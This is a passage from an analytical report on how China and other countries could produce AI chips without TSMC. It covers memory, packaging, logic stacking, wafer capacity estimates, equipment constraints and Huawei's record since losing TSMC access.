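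The newest HBM is more exposed to a cutoff. Memory companies made their own base dies up to HBM3E. For HBM4, SK Hynix turned to TSMC, while Samsung uses its own foundry. If a cutoff happened, SK Hynix could go back to HBM3E or redesign the base die for another manufacturer.

A mature-node chip would lose little by falling back to HBM3E. Nvidia's Rubin needs HBM4's 22 TB/s to supply its very fast logic with data. A 7 nm chip with the 950's arithmetic speed and the B300's memory would have almost seven times as much bandwidth per operation as the B300. It would be poor at training but good at decode.

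Packaging is the bigger problem, because TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips in Taiwan. Three other companies could take over some of it:

- **Amkor**, an American packaging company, has large plants in South Korea and is building one in Arizona.
- **Intel** connects dies with small silicon bridges embedded in the package, so it does not need a full interposer. It has packaging plants in New Mexico and Malaysia.
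- **Samsung** makes leading-edge logic, HBM and advanced packages itself, so it could produce a complete AI chip without Taiwan.

Their capacity for very large AI packages is much smaller than TSMC's. TSMC's largest packages in 2026 have 5.5 times the area of the reticle limit, and it plans to reach 14 times by 2028. Interposers usually contain only wiring, so mature fabs can make them and they are not the difficulty.

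A chip designed for TSMC's packaging also needs changes before another company can assemble it. These changes add less delay if the chip is also moving to a 7 nm process, because its designers have to redo the logic die anyway and can plan for the new package at the same time.

China has its own packaging industry. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack HBM from CXMT's wafers. These firms would help China under export controls, but the rest of the world could not count on them if a war with China cut off Taiwan's chip supply.

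### More dies in one package

Putting more dies in each package can also make up for low transistor density. Huawei's planned Ascend 970, for example, would need 3.3 times the logic area of the 950, or about 2,700 mm² instead of 800, to be four times as fast with only 1.2 times the density and the same clock speed and design. That is more than three dies of the maximum size, before adding any memory.

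Larger packages fail more often. A manufacturer can test logic dies and memory stacks before assembly and discard the bad ones, but it can't test the joints in advance. If each component attaches successfully with probability p, a package with n components works with probability:

`package yield = p^n`

The 910C has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, for a total of ten large components. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the packages work, which implies a success rate of 97.8% for each component. At the same rate, only 64% of packages with twenty components would work.

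Each failed package also wastes good parts. With an 80% package yield, 2 million HBM stacks would be enough for 200,000 working 910Cs instead of 250,000. A country short of memory therefore loses more from a failed package than the cost of its logic dies.

Adding dies increases computing power only if memory is added too. Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, according to Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026). Its 4-bit speed will be 4 petaflops, double that of the 950DT, according to 李's report from Huawei's annual conference, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (2026). Its memory will also double, to 288 GB, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

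The two chips therefore provide the same peak speed per gigabyte of memory, about 14 trillion operations per second. As long as HBM limits production, replacing the 950DT with the 960DT would give Huawei half as many chips but the same total peak speed. Total memory bandwidth would rise by a fifth, because each 960DT has 2.4 times the bandwidth of a 950DT.

Huawei could instead put less memory beside each logic die. Nvidia is considering the same step for its Rubin Ultra, which was originally planned with 1 TB of memory. It has looked at configurations as small as 192 GB. For Huawei, this would shift the shortage from memory towards SMIC's wafers.

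### Stacking logic on logic

A manufacturer can also stack one logic die on top of another. HBM stacks connect their layers with solder bumps, but these are too large and too far apart to split a logic circuit between two layers. Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The manufacturer polishes two wafers, aligns them face to face, presses them together and heats them. The insulating surfaces fuse, and the copper pads in them expand until they join.

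Huawei uses this in a design method it calls LogicFolding, which Tingbo He introduced in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026). Engineers find the long wires that slow a circuit, then split the circuit between two layers so that signals travel a few micrometres vertically instead of hundreds across the die. Shorter wires hold less charge, which saves energy, and need fewer buffers, the amplifiers that keep signals strong.

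The first product is the Kirin 2026 phone processor. Tingbo He (2026) reports in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* that its connections are 1.5 micrometres apart, compared with about 10 micrometres in some of the most advanced commercial logic chips. The processor has 50 million of these connections, and 10–15% of them carry signals.

Huawei reports that transistor density rose by 54%, from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre, and that power fell by 41%. Both claims need qualification.

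The density figure divides the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one. Huawei also puts the previous chip at 155 million transistors per square millimetre, while Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million. Applying the 54% gain to the measured figure gives about 174 million, less than the 224 million that TSMC's N3P has in a single layer. Analysts cited in Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) also suspected that the density calculations were inflated. Stacking does not save wafers, because each layer is a separate piece of silicon.

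The 41% applies to the fast processor core, running one benchmark at the same performance as its predecessor. Under similar conditions, power fell by 58% in the graphics processor and 66% in the part that runs AI models. The AI part is the most relevant here, but much of its saving did not come directly from shorter wires. Huawei used the extra transistors to build four large cores instead of one large and two small ones, then ran them at a 63% lower clock speed and reduced the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 V.

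Energy per operation depends on the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone would cut power by 58%. The remaining reduction is about a fifth, which fits Huawei's statement that wires in typical cores became 20% shorter. A designer could get some of the voltage saving on a flat chip by using a larger die and running it slowly.

### Heat and yield on large dies

Data centre operators usually want their chips to run fast, and stacking causes more heat at high speeds. At full speed, the folded AI cores are 2.4 times as fast as their predecessor but produce more heat per square millimetre. Even at equal performance, the power density of the chip's signal processor rose by about a quarter, because its power fell by 25% while its footprint shrank by 40%. Huawei says the next version fixes this.

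Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip uses perhaps 10 W, compared with hundreds of watts for an Ascend. Heat from the lower layer also has to pass through the upper one. Huawei can place hot circuits away from each other, but this is harder on a large AI die, which is mostly arithmetic units that are all busy at once.

Yield is an even greater obstacle. Huawei bonds whole wafers because machines can align two wafers much more precisely than individual dies. This joins each die to the one opposite it, whether or not both work. For a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield, about half of the pairs are good. At the same defect density, the share is 12% for the 400 mm² dies of the Ascend 950 and slightly over 1% for 800 mm² dies. Spare circuits can make some defective pairs usable, but bonding errors ruin other pairs.

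The alternative is to test the dies first and bond only the good ones. This avoids most of the wasted pairs, but the placement is less accurate, so the connections have to be farther apart and folding the circuit brings less benefit.

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in an AI chip for the first time around 2030, in the Ascend 990. Until then it will practise on phone chips, which sell in the tens of millions. It aims to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, a density it describes as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Epoch AI says Nvidia's Feynman chip will reportedly stack logic in 2028, starting from a 1.6 nm-class process.

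Export controls leave this path partly open. They do not cover most of the machines for aligning and bonding wafers, but they restrict some of the equipment for making the vertical connections through the silicon that stacks of three or more layers need. The Dutch company Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines for individual dies, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

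### 14 nm logic bonded to memory

Wei Shaojun, a chip researcher at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, has proposed using even older 14 nm logic with DRAM bonded directly to it. Wei has argued that the result could compete with Nvidia's 4 nm chips.

The argument for bonding memory to the face of the logic die is that bandwidth can then grow as fast as arithmetic. In a conventional AI chip, data from the memory enters through the edges of the logic die. Doubling the width of a square die gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge, whereas memory bonded to the face can connect across the whole surface. The design would also need neither HBM stacks nor SMIC's scarce 7 nm capacity.

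Bonded memory does not improve the transistors, however. In the scaling table from *Defying Moore*, a 12 nm transistor takes up 4.5 times as much area as a 5 nm transistor and uses 2.3 times as much power. A 14 nm transistor is slightly worse than a 12 nm one. Removing the 26% of running time that the article attributes to waiting for memory would make a 12 nm chip 1.35 times as fast, while moving to 3 nm would make it 2.9 times as fast.

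Bonded memory could speed up decode much more than training or prefill. A chip that spends 90% of its decode time waiting for memory could become up to ten times as fast if that wait were eliminated. A 14 nm chip with bonded memory might then be competitive at generating text while remaining far behind in training and prefill. Its designers would also have to keep the memory cool, because DRAM loses its charge faster at high temperatures and a 14 nm die produces a lot of heat for the work it does.

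Chinese companies have demonstrated parts of this. The memory maker YMTC uses hybrid bonding in the flash memory it sells, and Huawei has bonded logic to logic in a phone chip. Both tasks are easier than bonding DRAM to a large, hot AI die, because flash memory runs cool and tolerates defects, and phone dies are small. These products are therefore better evidence for the manufacturing method than for Wei's comparison with Nvidia. Interest in the idea is growing, and Ma reports that 3D integration and computing inside memory were central topics at an AI computing conference in Beijing in September 2026.

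### Linking thousands of chips

A company with weak chips can also connect more of them. Nvidia and Huawei both group chips into scale-up domains, in which the fastest links connect all the chips. Outside a domain, data travels over a slower network.

The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the data each chip can send.

| System | Chips | Speed per chip (TB/s) | Full speed between any chips |
|---|---|---|---|
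| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | No |

A full SuperPoD of Ascend 950s would have a peak 4-bit speed of about 16,400 petaflops. Seventeen Nvidia racks, with 1,224 B300s in total, would match that, but each Nvidia chip would communicate between racks at 0.1 TB/s, a ninth of its speed within a rack. On paper, Huawei's system therefore has an advantage for jobs that need more than the 72 Nvidia chips in one rack.

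Much of this advantage depends on where the data has to go. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the full system. Chips share the links between groups. Each chip can send data into the network at the 1 TB/s shown in the table, but the data may arrive much more slowly if many chips are sending at once.

Huawei has not published the capacity of the shared links, so this example assumes that the links leaving each group can carry a quarter of what its chips can send. If all 1,024 chips sent data to other groups at the same time, each would get 0.25 TB/s, and its arithmetic units would have to wait for data. If every chip communicated equally with all the others, 87.5% of the traffic would leave its group and less than 1% would stay within a rack. Software therefore has to place the parts of a job that exchange the most data close together.

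Mixture-of-experts models are easier to spread over many weaker chips. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives each chip less to store and compute. The messages between chips are small, so how quickly a chip can start and receive a message matters more than how much data its links can carry. Linking many weaker chips works less well for training a model that requires them to constantly exchange large blocks of data.

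Google already connects 9,216 of its TPUs in one system, so such large domains are practical, though performance there also depends on the chips' positions. Nvidia could build them too, but it has less reason to because its faster chips can keep more of the communication within a single rack.

Huawei's systems have so far been smaller than announced. In September 2025 it presented the 8,192-chip SuperPoD and a successor with 15,488 chips (TechNode, *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025*, 2025). The machine it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, with the full version still planned for the end of the year (董, *华为全联接大会*, 2026). The successor now has 4,096 chips (杨, *2026华为全联接大会*, 2026). Huawei has more experience with the 384-chip CloudMatrix generation, having deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C by September 2026 (TechNode, *Huawei unveils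 what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026).

Large systems also have more parts that can fail. The 4,096-chip system would have needed 48,000 conventional optical modules, the devices that convert electrical signals to light. Huawei instead uses 5,500 larger units mounted close to the chips. It says this saves 550 kW, or about 134 W per chip, and doubles the time the system runs between failures.

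Training clusters are larger than any of these domains, so they still need the slower network. According to 李, Huawei says its new interconnect raised the utilization of a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35% of peak speed. If that holds for customers' own models, the same chips would do 1.75 times as much work, almost the gain from a new chip generation, without more memory or logic wafers for the Ascends themselves.

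The network also needs its own chips. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made the switch chips for the CloudMatrix and that Huawei obtained them through shell companies. If Huawei had to make them at SMIC, it would have fewer wafers for Ascend dies.

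## How many wafers older fabs could supply

Published estimates of China's 7 nm-class capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues projected that SMIC alone would reach 45,000 wafer starts per month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the first figure conservative. In February 2026, two people told Nikkei Asia that China as a whole was making fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years.

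KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, which reprints the Nikkei article, gives no time period for its figure of 20,000 wafers. The figure is almost certainly monthly, because 20,000 wafers a year would cover only about a fifth of Huawei's phone processors.

A third estimate, from the bank UBS, is 30,000–50,000 wafers per month for 2025. This is more likely the capacity that several advanced Chinese fabs added that year than a total, because the UBS note describes their "combined capacity expansion". Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* treats it as China's total at 22/28 nm and below, which would leave far fewer wafers at 7 nm. UBS also expected 50,000–60,000 for 2026 and reported a Chinese target of 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027. Capacity would reach that target at a fairly steady pace if the yearly figures are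 additions, but would have to almost triple in 2027 if they are totals.

### Checking the estimates against finished chips

Figures for finished chips give a rough check on wafer supply. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with its Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Cambricon, the next-largest customer, aims for 500,000 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

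The table converts these quantities into wafers, assuming that either 70% or 60% of Huawei's phone dies work. It applies the phone dies' defect density to the larger dies, and assumes that a fifth of Ascend packages fail and that each Cambricon chip has one large die.

| Product | Wafers per month at 70% | Wafers per month at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin processors, average since 2023 | 8,200 | 9,600 |
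| Ascend 950 | 4,500 | 6,900 |
| Ascend 910C, if SMIC made all the dies | 6,400 | 13,400 |
| Cambricon | 3,000 | 6,200 |
| Total | 22,000 | 36,000 |
| Total without the 910C | 16,000 | 23,000 |

The last row matters because many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC. The tally leaves out server processors and smaller designers' chips, but some of the Kirin products probably use smaller dies than assumed here. Overall, the tally is consistent with actual production of about 20,000 to 40,000 wafers per month in 2026.

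Nikkei's figure is at the bottom of this range, and Patel and colleagues' figures are above it. The figures may differ partly because some measure output and others measure capacity. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said early in 2026 that the company had bought some key machines in advance but might not be able to use them that year because it still lacked the equipment that goes with them. An estimate based on machine purchases would count such machines as capacity before they produced any wafers.

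### Expansion at SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei

SMIC's total capacity in mid-2026 was equivalent to 1.1 million 200 mm wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). That equals about 490,000 of the 300 mm wafers used for advanced chips, so 7 nm-class production uses a small part of SMIC's capacity on any of the estimates.

Zhao expected SMIC to add about 40,000 300 mm-equivalent wafers a month during 2026, across all processes. According to TrendForce's summary, the Financial Times had reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in the same year. Doubling from 20,000 wafers a month would take half of that expansion, while doubling from 45,000 would take more than all of it. The two statements are therefore more consistent with the lower starting point, near Nikkei's figure, unless SMIC's public figures omit some of its advanced lines.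 One executive told Nikkei that the company does not explicitly describe any of its facilities as advanced.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is preparing a 7 nm process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai. It plans capacity for a few thousand wafers per month by the end of 2026, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters report. The chip designer Biren, which lost access to TSMC in 2023, was using the line for prototypes. In August, James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry.

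The fabs linked to Huawei are the largest unknown. The Financial Times' sources expected one fab dedicated to Huawei's AI chips to start production by the end of 2025 and two more to follow in 2026. The three plants could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. Their ownership is unclear, although Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates them. They also estimate that Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer that year. That could buy a lot of capacity, but purchases are weak evidence of working production lines because machines can sit idle, as they have at SMIC.

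To reach 100,000 wafers per month, China needs these other fabs, because if SMIC started from 20,000, it would have to devote two years of expansion at its 2026 pace entirely to 7 nm. One of Nikkei's sources also mentioned a goal of adding another 500,000 wafers by 2030, which would be more than SMIC's present capacity on all processes and close to half of the world's capacity at 7 nm and below. SEMI's *Semiconductor capacity will exceed 10 million wafers by 2028* puts that world capacity at 850,000 wafers per month in 2024 and 1.4 million in 2028. The 100,000 target is ambitious but conceivable by 2028, but the 2030 target is not credible without a breakthrough in Chinese lithography.

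### From wafers to H100-equivalents

Suppose that SMIC used 20,000 wafers per month only for Ascend 950s. The conversion takes five steps:

1. In a year, the fabs would process 240,000 wafers.
2. Each wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm², for a total of 34.3 million.
3. At a yield of 35%, 12 million of the dies would work.
4. Each package needs two, so there would be enough for 6 million packages.
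5. Each Ascend 950 has about half the peak speed of an H100, so the total would be 3 million H100-equivalents a year.

One wafer therefore supplies about 12.5 H100-equivalents. The result rises in proportion to capacity and yield:

| Wafers per month | Packages per year at 35% yield | H100-equivalents at 35% yield | H100-equivalents at 22% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6 million | 3.0 million | 1.9 million |
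| 45,000 | 13.5 million | 6.8 million | 4.2 million |
| 60,000 | 18 million | 9.0 million | 5.7 million |
| 100,000 | 30 million | 15.0 million | 9.4 million |

These are upper limits. If a fifth of the packages failed, 20,000 wafers would supply 2.4 million H100-equivalents and 100,000 wafers would supply 12 million. For now, HBM limits production much more. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, even with smuggled and stockpiled memory, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

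The table also shows that if China solved its memory problem, it could use 100,000 wafers per month to make about two-thirds as much AI computing power as Nvidia did in 2026. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, when the same Chinese output would be only 15% of Nvidia's.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) is more pessimistic about yield. It concluded in March that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips because too few of their large dies would work. Huawei was already mass-producing the Ascend 950PR by then, but its dies were less than half the maximum size. The objection is sound for the largest dies, which would provide only a third as much working silicon per wafer.

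SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished, packaged Ascend chips, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. A production line that opens in December 2026 would therefore deliver its first AI chips around August 2027.

### Scanners and the time they need

The immersion scanner is the machine that most clearly separates China's 7 nm capacity from its older capacity. This DUV machine has a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets it print finer lines. Chinese-made scanners reach only the 28 nm generation, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, so Hua Hong probably depends on ASML's machines, as SMIC does.

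Patel and colleagues point out that ASML's NXT:1980 series can make 7 nm-class logic and that export rules allow it into China, even into some of SMIC's facilities. ASML cannot sell its best DUV machines in China. The export limit is an alignment error of 1.5 nm, and newer machines achieve less than 1 nm. The difference matters most for layers that need multipatterning.

A rough calculation shows how many scanners a 7 nm fab needs. ASML rates one common version of the NXT:1980 at 275 wafers an hour. If downtime and slower exposures reduce that to 60% on average, one machine performs about 119,000 exposures a month. ASML's old estimate of 34 lithography steps for a DUV-only 7 nm process then gives:

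`119,000 exposures / 34 exposures per wafer = 3,500 wafers per month`

Six such scanners could therefore support 20,000 wafers per month, and 29 could support 100,000. SMIC's newer processes need more exposures than this, and a fab may run its most critical layers more slowly, so the number of scanners needed could be twice as high. Even then, China would need dozens of additional scanners rather than hundreds. As long as ASML is allowed to sell this series to Chinese customers, a shortage of scanners alone is unlikely to stop the expansion.

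Chinese scanners could help indirectly. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment presented a new machine in November and says that units in mass production have processed more than 10 million wafers in total, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The machine is a dry scanner, without water between the lens and the wafer, so it cannot print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip. But every chip also has coarse layers, and a fab that prints those with Chinese machines can save its imported scanners for the finer ones.

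### Etching, deposition and maintenance

Multipatterning shifts much of the work from scanners to other machines. Each halving of the line spacing takes another round of deposition and etching, so a fab moving from 28 nm to 7 nm needs many more deposition and etching tools for the same number of wafers. It must also measure the pattern after many steps, because an undetected error early in the process ruins everything built on top of it.

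China is better placed in other chipmaking equipment than in lithography. A Bernstein analyst told Nikkei that the country's equipment industry had made meaningful progress in everything except lithography, but Nikkei also reported that foreign machines still perform far better than domestic ones. Hua Hong developed its 7 nm process with support from Chinese suppliers, including the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier.

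Gaps between countries' export rules have also helped Chinese companies stockpile equipment. Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls about six months late, or not at all, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese companies use the interval to order years' worth of machines. Many of the main Japanese suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. But a stockpile is only useful if it contains a complete set of tools, and SMIC's trouble finding supporting equipment suggests that its purchases were uneven.

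The stockpiled machines also need maintenance. Scanners' laser parts and optical components wear out, and the manufacturers' engineers regularly recalibrate the machines. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted its citizens from supporting advanced Chinese fabs, and since September 2024 the Dutch government has required export licences for the NXT:1980 series. If ASML stopped supplying parts altogether, output would probably decline gradually, because a fab can dismantle some machines to keep others running. Yields at 7 nm would fall first, because multipatterning requires more precise alignment than a 28 nm process does.

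### Converting 28 nm lines to 7 nm

China has far more capacity at 28 nm and above than at 7 nm, so converting older lines is one possible way to expand 7 nm production quickly. Hua Hong's Fab 6, which makes 22 nm and 28 nm logic chips, is a partial precedent because the company is adding its 7 nm process at the same site. However, the Reuters report does not mention taking older lines out of service, so the 7 nm line may consist of new equipment in an existing fab.

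A converted fab could keep its building, clean room, water and power supply, and many of its cleaning and polishing machines. A 28 nm fab already uses immersion scanners to print its finest layers, and it could keep any that align accurately enough. A converted fab would need many more etching and deposition machines, as well as new tools for making FinFETs.

The fab would also produce fewer wafers. Suppose a 28 nm process needs ten immersion exposures and a 7 nm process needs 34. If scanners were the bottleneck, a line that started 40,000 wafers per month could start about 11,800 after conversion to 7 nm. On the yield assumptions above, those wafers would supply 1.8 million H100-equivalents a year.

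Conversion could still be profitable, because a 7 nm wafer at SMIC's reported premium sells for about six times the company's average revenue per wafer. The fab would earn more even with less than a third of the output. The larger obstacle in 2026 is that older chips are scarce too. Zhao said that demand for mature chips that support AI processors had greatly exceeded expectations, and that customers had already booked one type of power-management chip through the end of 2027. AI servers need these chips alongside their Ascend processors, so converting too many lines would create another bottleneck. SMIC is instead considering adding machines where its existing fabs have free space.

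Converting lines is therefore possible, but it takes most of the same scarce tools as building a new one. It mainly saves construction time.

### Who gets China's 7 nm wafers

Huawei competes with many other companies for SMIC's output. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, say this capacity is a more immediate constraint on China's attempt to replace Nvidia than the country's ability to design chips. Less than a year earlier, Patel and colleagues had instead expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips, which they estimated would need at most 20,000 wafers per month, and saw high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the limit.

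Both can be right, because companies receive different amounts of capacity. Central and local governments help decide which designers get it, according to Nikkei's sources. Huawei receives the most, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip division T-Head, Sugon, and smaller firms such as Moore Threads and MetaX. Huawei can therefore run out of memory while it still has wafers, while a company that receives few wafers can run out of those first. Chips that use ordinary memory instead of HBM, such as the 950PR, also make SMIC's wafer supply, rather than memory, more likely to be the limit.

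Phones are the largest competing use. A wafer yields either about 320 phone processors or enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s. If Huawei gave up the 8,200 phone wafers per month estimated above, SMIC could use them to make the logic dies for 1.2 million H100-equivalents a year, more than Huawei's whole AI output in 2026. Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for Huawei to make so many phone chips, because other Chinese phone makers can still buy theirs from TSMC.

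That reserve would disappear in a stricter cutoff. Xiaomi and Oppo have relied on TSMC for their phone processors, and Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has also obtained server processors and network chips from TSMC. If China lost TSMC completely, all of these products would need wafers from the same domestic lines as the Ascends. The government could give AI chips priority, but the country would have fewer phones and servers, and AI data centres need ordinary server processors too.

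Carmakers compete mostly for capacity on older processes. Industrial and automotive customers provided 17% of SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, the same share as smartphones, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026). Most chips in a car control motors, power and sensors and do not need 7 nm, though computers for driver assistance are the main exception. Demand from carmakers therefore makes it harder to convert 28 nm lines but takes few of the existing 7 nm wafers.

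The competition will probably get worse before it eases. In November, Zhao said the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028, and that computing chips might remain scarce after that.

### Mature fabs outside China and Taiwan

If the whole world lost Taiwan's fabs, the substitute fabs would be in South Korea, the United States, Europe and Japan. They have better equipment than SMIC, but TSMC makes its 7 nm chips only in Taiwan, so the choice of processes is narrower than one would expect from the number of fabs.

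Samsung is the strongest candidate. It has a 7 nm process that uses EUV and an 8 nm process that uses only DUV. Nvidia used the 8 nm process for its 2020 gaming GPUs, and Nintendo uses it for the processor in the Switch 2. Samsung also has 14 nm production, which it used to make Baidu's first-generation Kunlun AI chip.

Intel's closest equivalent to SMIC's technology is Intel 7, which uses DUV and quadruple patterning. Intel makes PC and server processors on it in large quantities, but developed it around its own products. It had TSMC make its Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 AI accelerators, even though Gaudi 2 needed only a 7 nm process.

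GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018. Its most advanced processes are 14 nm and 12 nm, which it runs in New York State. TSMC's first fab in Japan was planned for 55,000 wafers per month and its German fab for 40,000, but both totals include 22/28 nm production. TSMC also makes 16 nm chips in Nanjing, but the rest of the world could not count on that supply in a war with China.

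Moving a new AI chip to one of these processes would take about two years. The redesign alone takes a year or longer. The fab then makes prototypes, which the designer tests and usually corrects, and the production wafers spend several more months in fabrication and packaging. Moving to Intel 7 would probably take longer, since few outside designers have worked with it. TSMC needs two to three years to build a new fab, so some replacement leading-edge capacity could be close to opening when the redesigned chips arrived.

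Restarting production of an older chip would be faster, because it was already designed for the right kind of process. The table compares three such chips with the Ascend 950. The calculations assume 0.1 defects per square centimetre outside China and use each chip's peak 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Process | Logic area (mm²) | Speed, relative to an H100 | H100-equivalents per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
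| Ascend 950 | SMIC N+3 | 2 × 400 | 0.50 | 12.5 |
| Nvidia A40 | Samsung 8 nm | 628 | 0.15 | 7 |
| Groq's first LPU | GlobalFoundries 14 nm | 725 | 0.19 | 7 |
| Nvidia V100 | TSMC 12 nm | 815 | 0.13 | 3.5 |

The A40, a data-centre version of Nvidia's 2020 gaming GPU, is the most practical of the three chips. It uses ordinary graphics memory, so it needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging, and Samsung makes its logic die in South Korea. Groq's LPU needs no external memory, but each chip holds only 230 MB, so a language model with 80 GB of parameters would need about 350 chips. The V100 might suit TSMC's Japanese fab, which has a related 12 nm process, but it needs HBM and advanced packaging.

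A new design would supply much more computing power per wafer than the A40. A chip like the Ascend 950, made at the low defect density assumed here, would yield about 24 H100-equivalents per wafer, twice as many as at SMIC. With 50,000 wafers per month, the world could make about 4 million H100-equivalents a year as A40s, or 14 million with the new design. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million in 2026.

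But Samsung and Intel would have to take those 50,000 wafers from other customers. Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and MediaTek also depend on TSMC and would be looking for new manufacturers at the same time. AI companies could probably outbid most of them, since a wafer of AI chips sells for far more than a wafer of phone processors. Governments might not let manufacturers allocate wafers by price alone while hospitals, carmakers and telephone networks were short of chips.

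## What happened to those already cut off

The estimates so far assume that chip designers can move to older processes and that fabs will then deliver the chips. Huawei has had to use older processes since 2020, two Russian processor companies since 2022, and many other Chinese designers since November 2026. Their experience gives a rough idea of how long replacement takes and how much performance is lost.

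### Huawei's phone processors

In May 2020 the US government extended its export controls to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American technology. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September. Huawei was then one of the two largest phone makers in the world, and its newest processor, the Kirin 9000, was among the first chips made on TSMC's 5 nm process.

Huawei kept selling phones built with stockpiled processors, but shipments fell from about 190 million in 2020 to about 35 million in 2021. Part of the fall was due to Huawei's sale of its budget brand Honor in November 2020 and the lack of Google's apps on its new phones since 2019. Qualcomm obtained US licences to supply Huawei with 4G-only processors, which kept some models on the market. By the third quarter of 2022, Huawei had used up its own processors, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

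Huawei's replacement chip, the Kirin 9000S, appeared in the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023, almost three years after TSMC's last delivery. TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC had made the chip on its 7 nm-class N+2 process. SMIC was already making 14 nm chips in 2020, and by 2021 it was supplying a simple 7 nm chip for mining bitcoin. The Kirin 9000S was about the same size as the Kirin 9000, and early tests put its speed close to that of leading phone processors from 2020 and 2021, so Huawei had lost about three years of progress.

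Huawei still does not have a manufacturing process as advanced as the one it lost. SMIC's newer N+3 process is about 18% less dense than the 5 nm process Huawei used in 2020. It is 38% less dense than Intel's 18A (James 2026, *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*).

Huawei's sales recovered better than the technology, with more than 100 million Kirin products shipped since 2023. But phones made this recovery easier, because SMIC's poor yields matter less for small dies and Huawei could charge high prices to loyal Chinese customers, who do not choose a phone by its processor alone.

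### The Ascend chips and their TSMC dies

TSMC made Huawei's first large AI chip, the Ascend 910 of 2019, on its 7 nm lines. Huawei rated it at 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, twice the peak speed of the V100, Nvidia's best chip at the time. In 2026 the Ascend 950 has about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, which puts Huawei four years behind, according to Epoch AI.

Huawei lost even more than this suggests, because for years it did not depend on Chinese fabs alone. In October 2024, TechInsights found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B. TSMC had made such dies for Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

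Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one logic die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two each. Together these chips contained at most 2.2 million logic dies. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.8 million. It obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC, enough for every Ascend it shipped in those two years.

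SMIC made Ascend dies too, and Huawei expected to have some of the TSMC stock left in 2026, so the mix of SMIC and TSMC dies is unclear. But Patel and colleagues conclude that output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. The memory was also foreign. These shipments are therefore weak evidence of what China could have produced alone.

The Ascend 950 is better evidence. Huawei is expected to make 990,000 of these chips in 2026 in versions that probably combine SMIC logic with Chinese memory. Together they equal about 500,000 H100s, or 2% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce. Huawei needed more than five years after losing access to TSMC to reach that level, and SMIC still makes the dies with imported machines.

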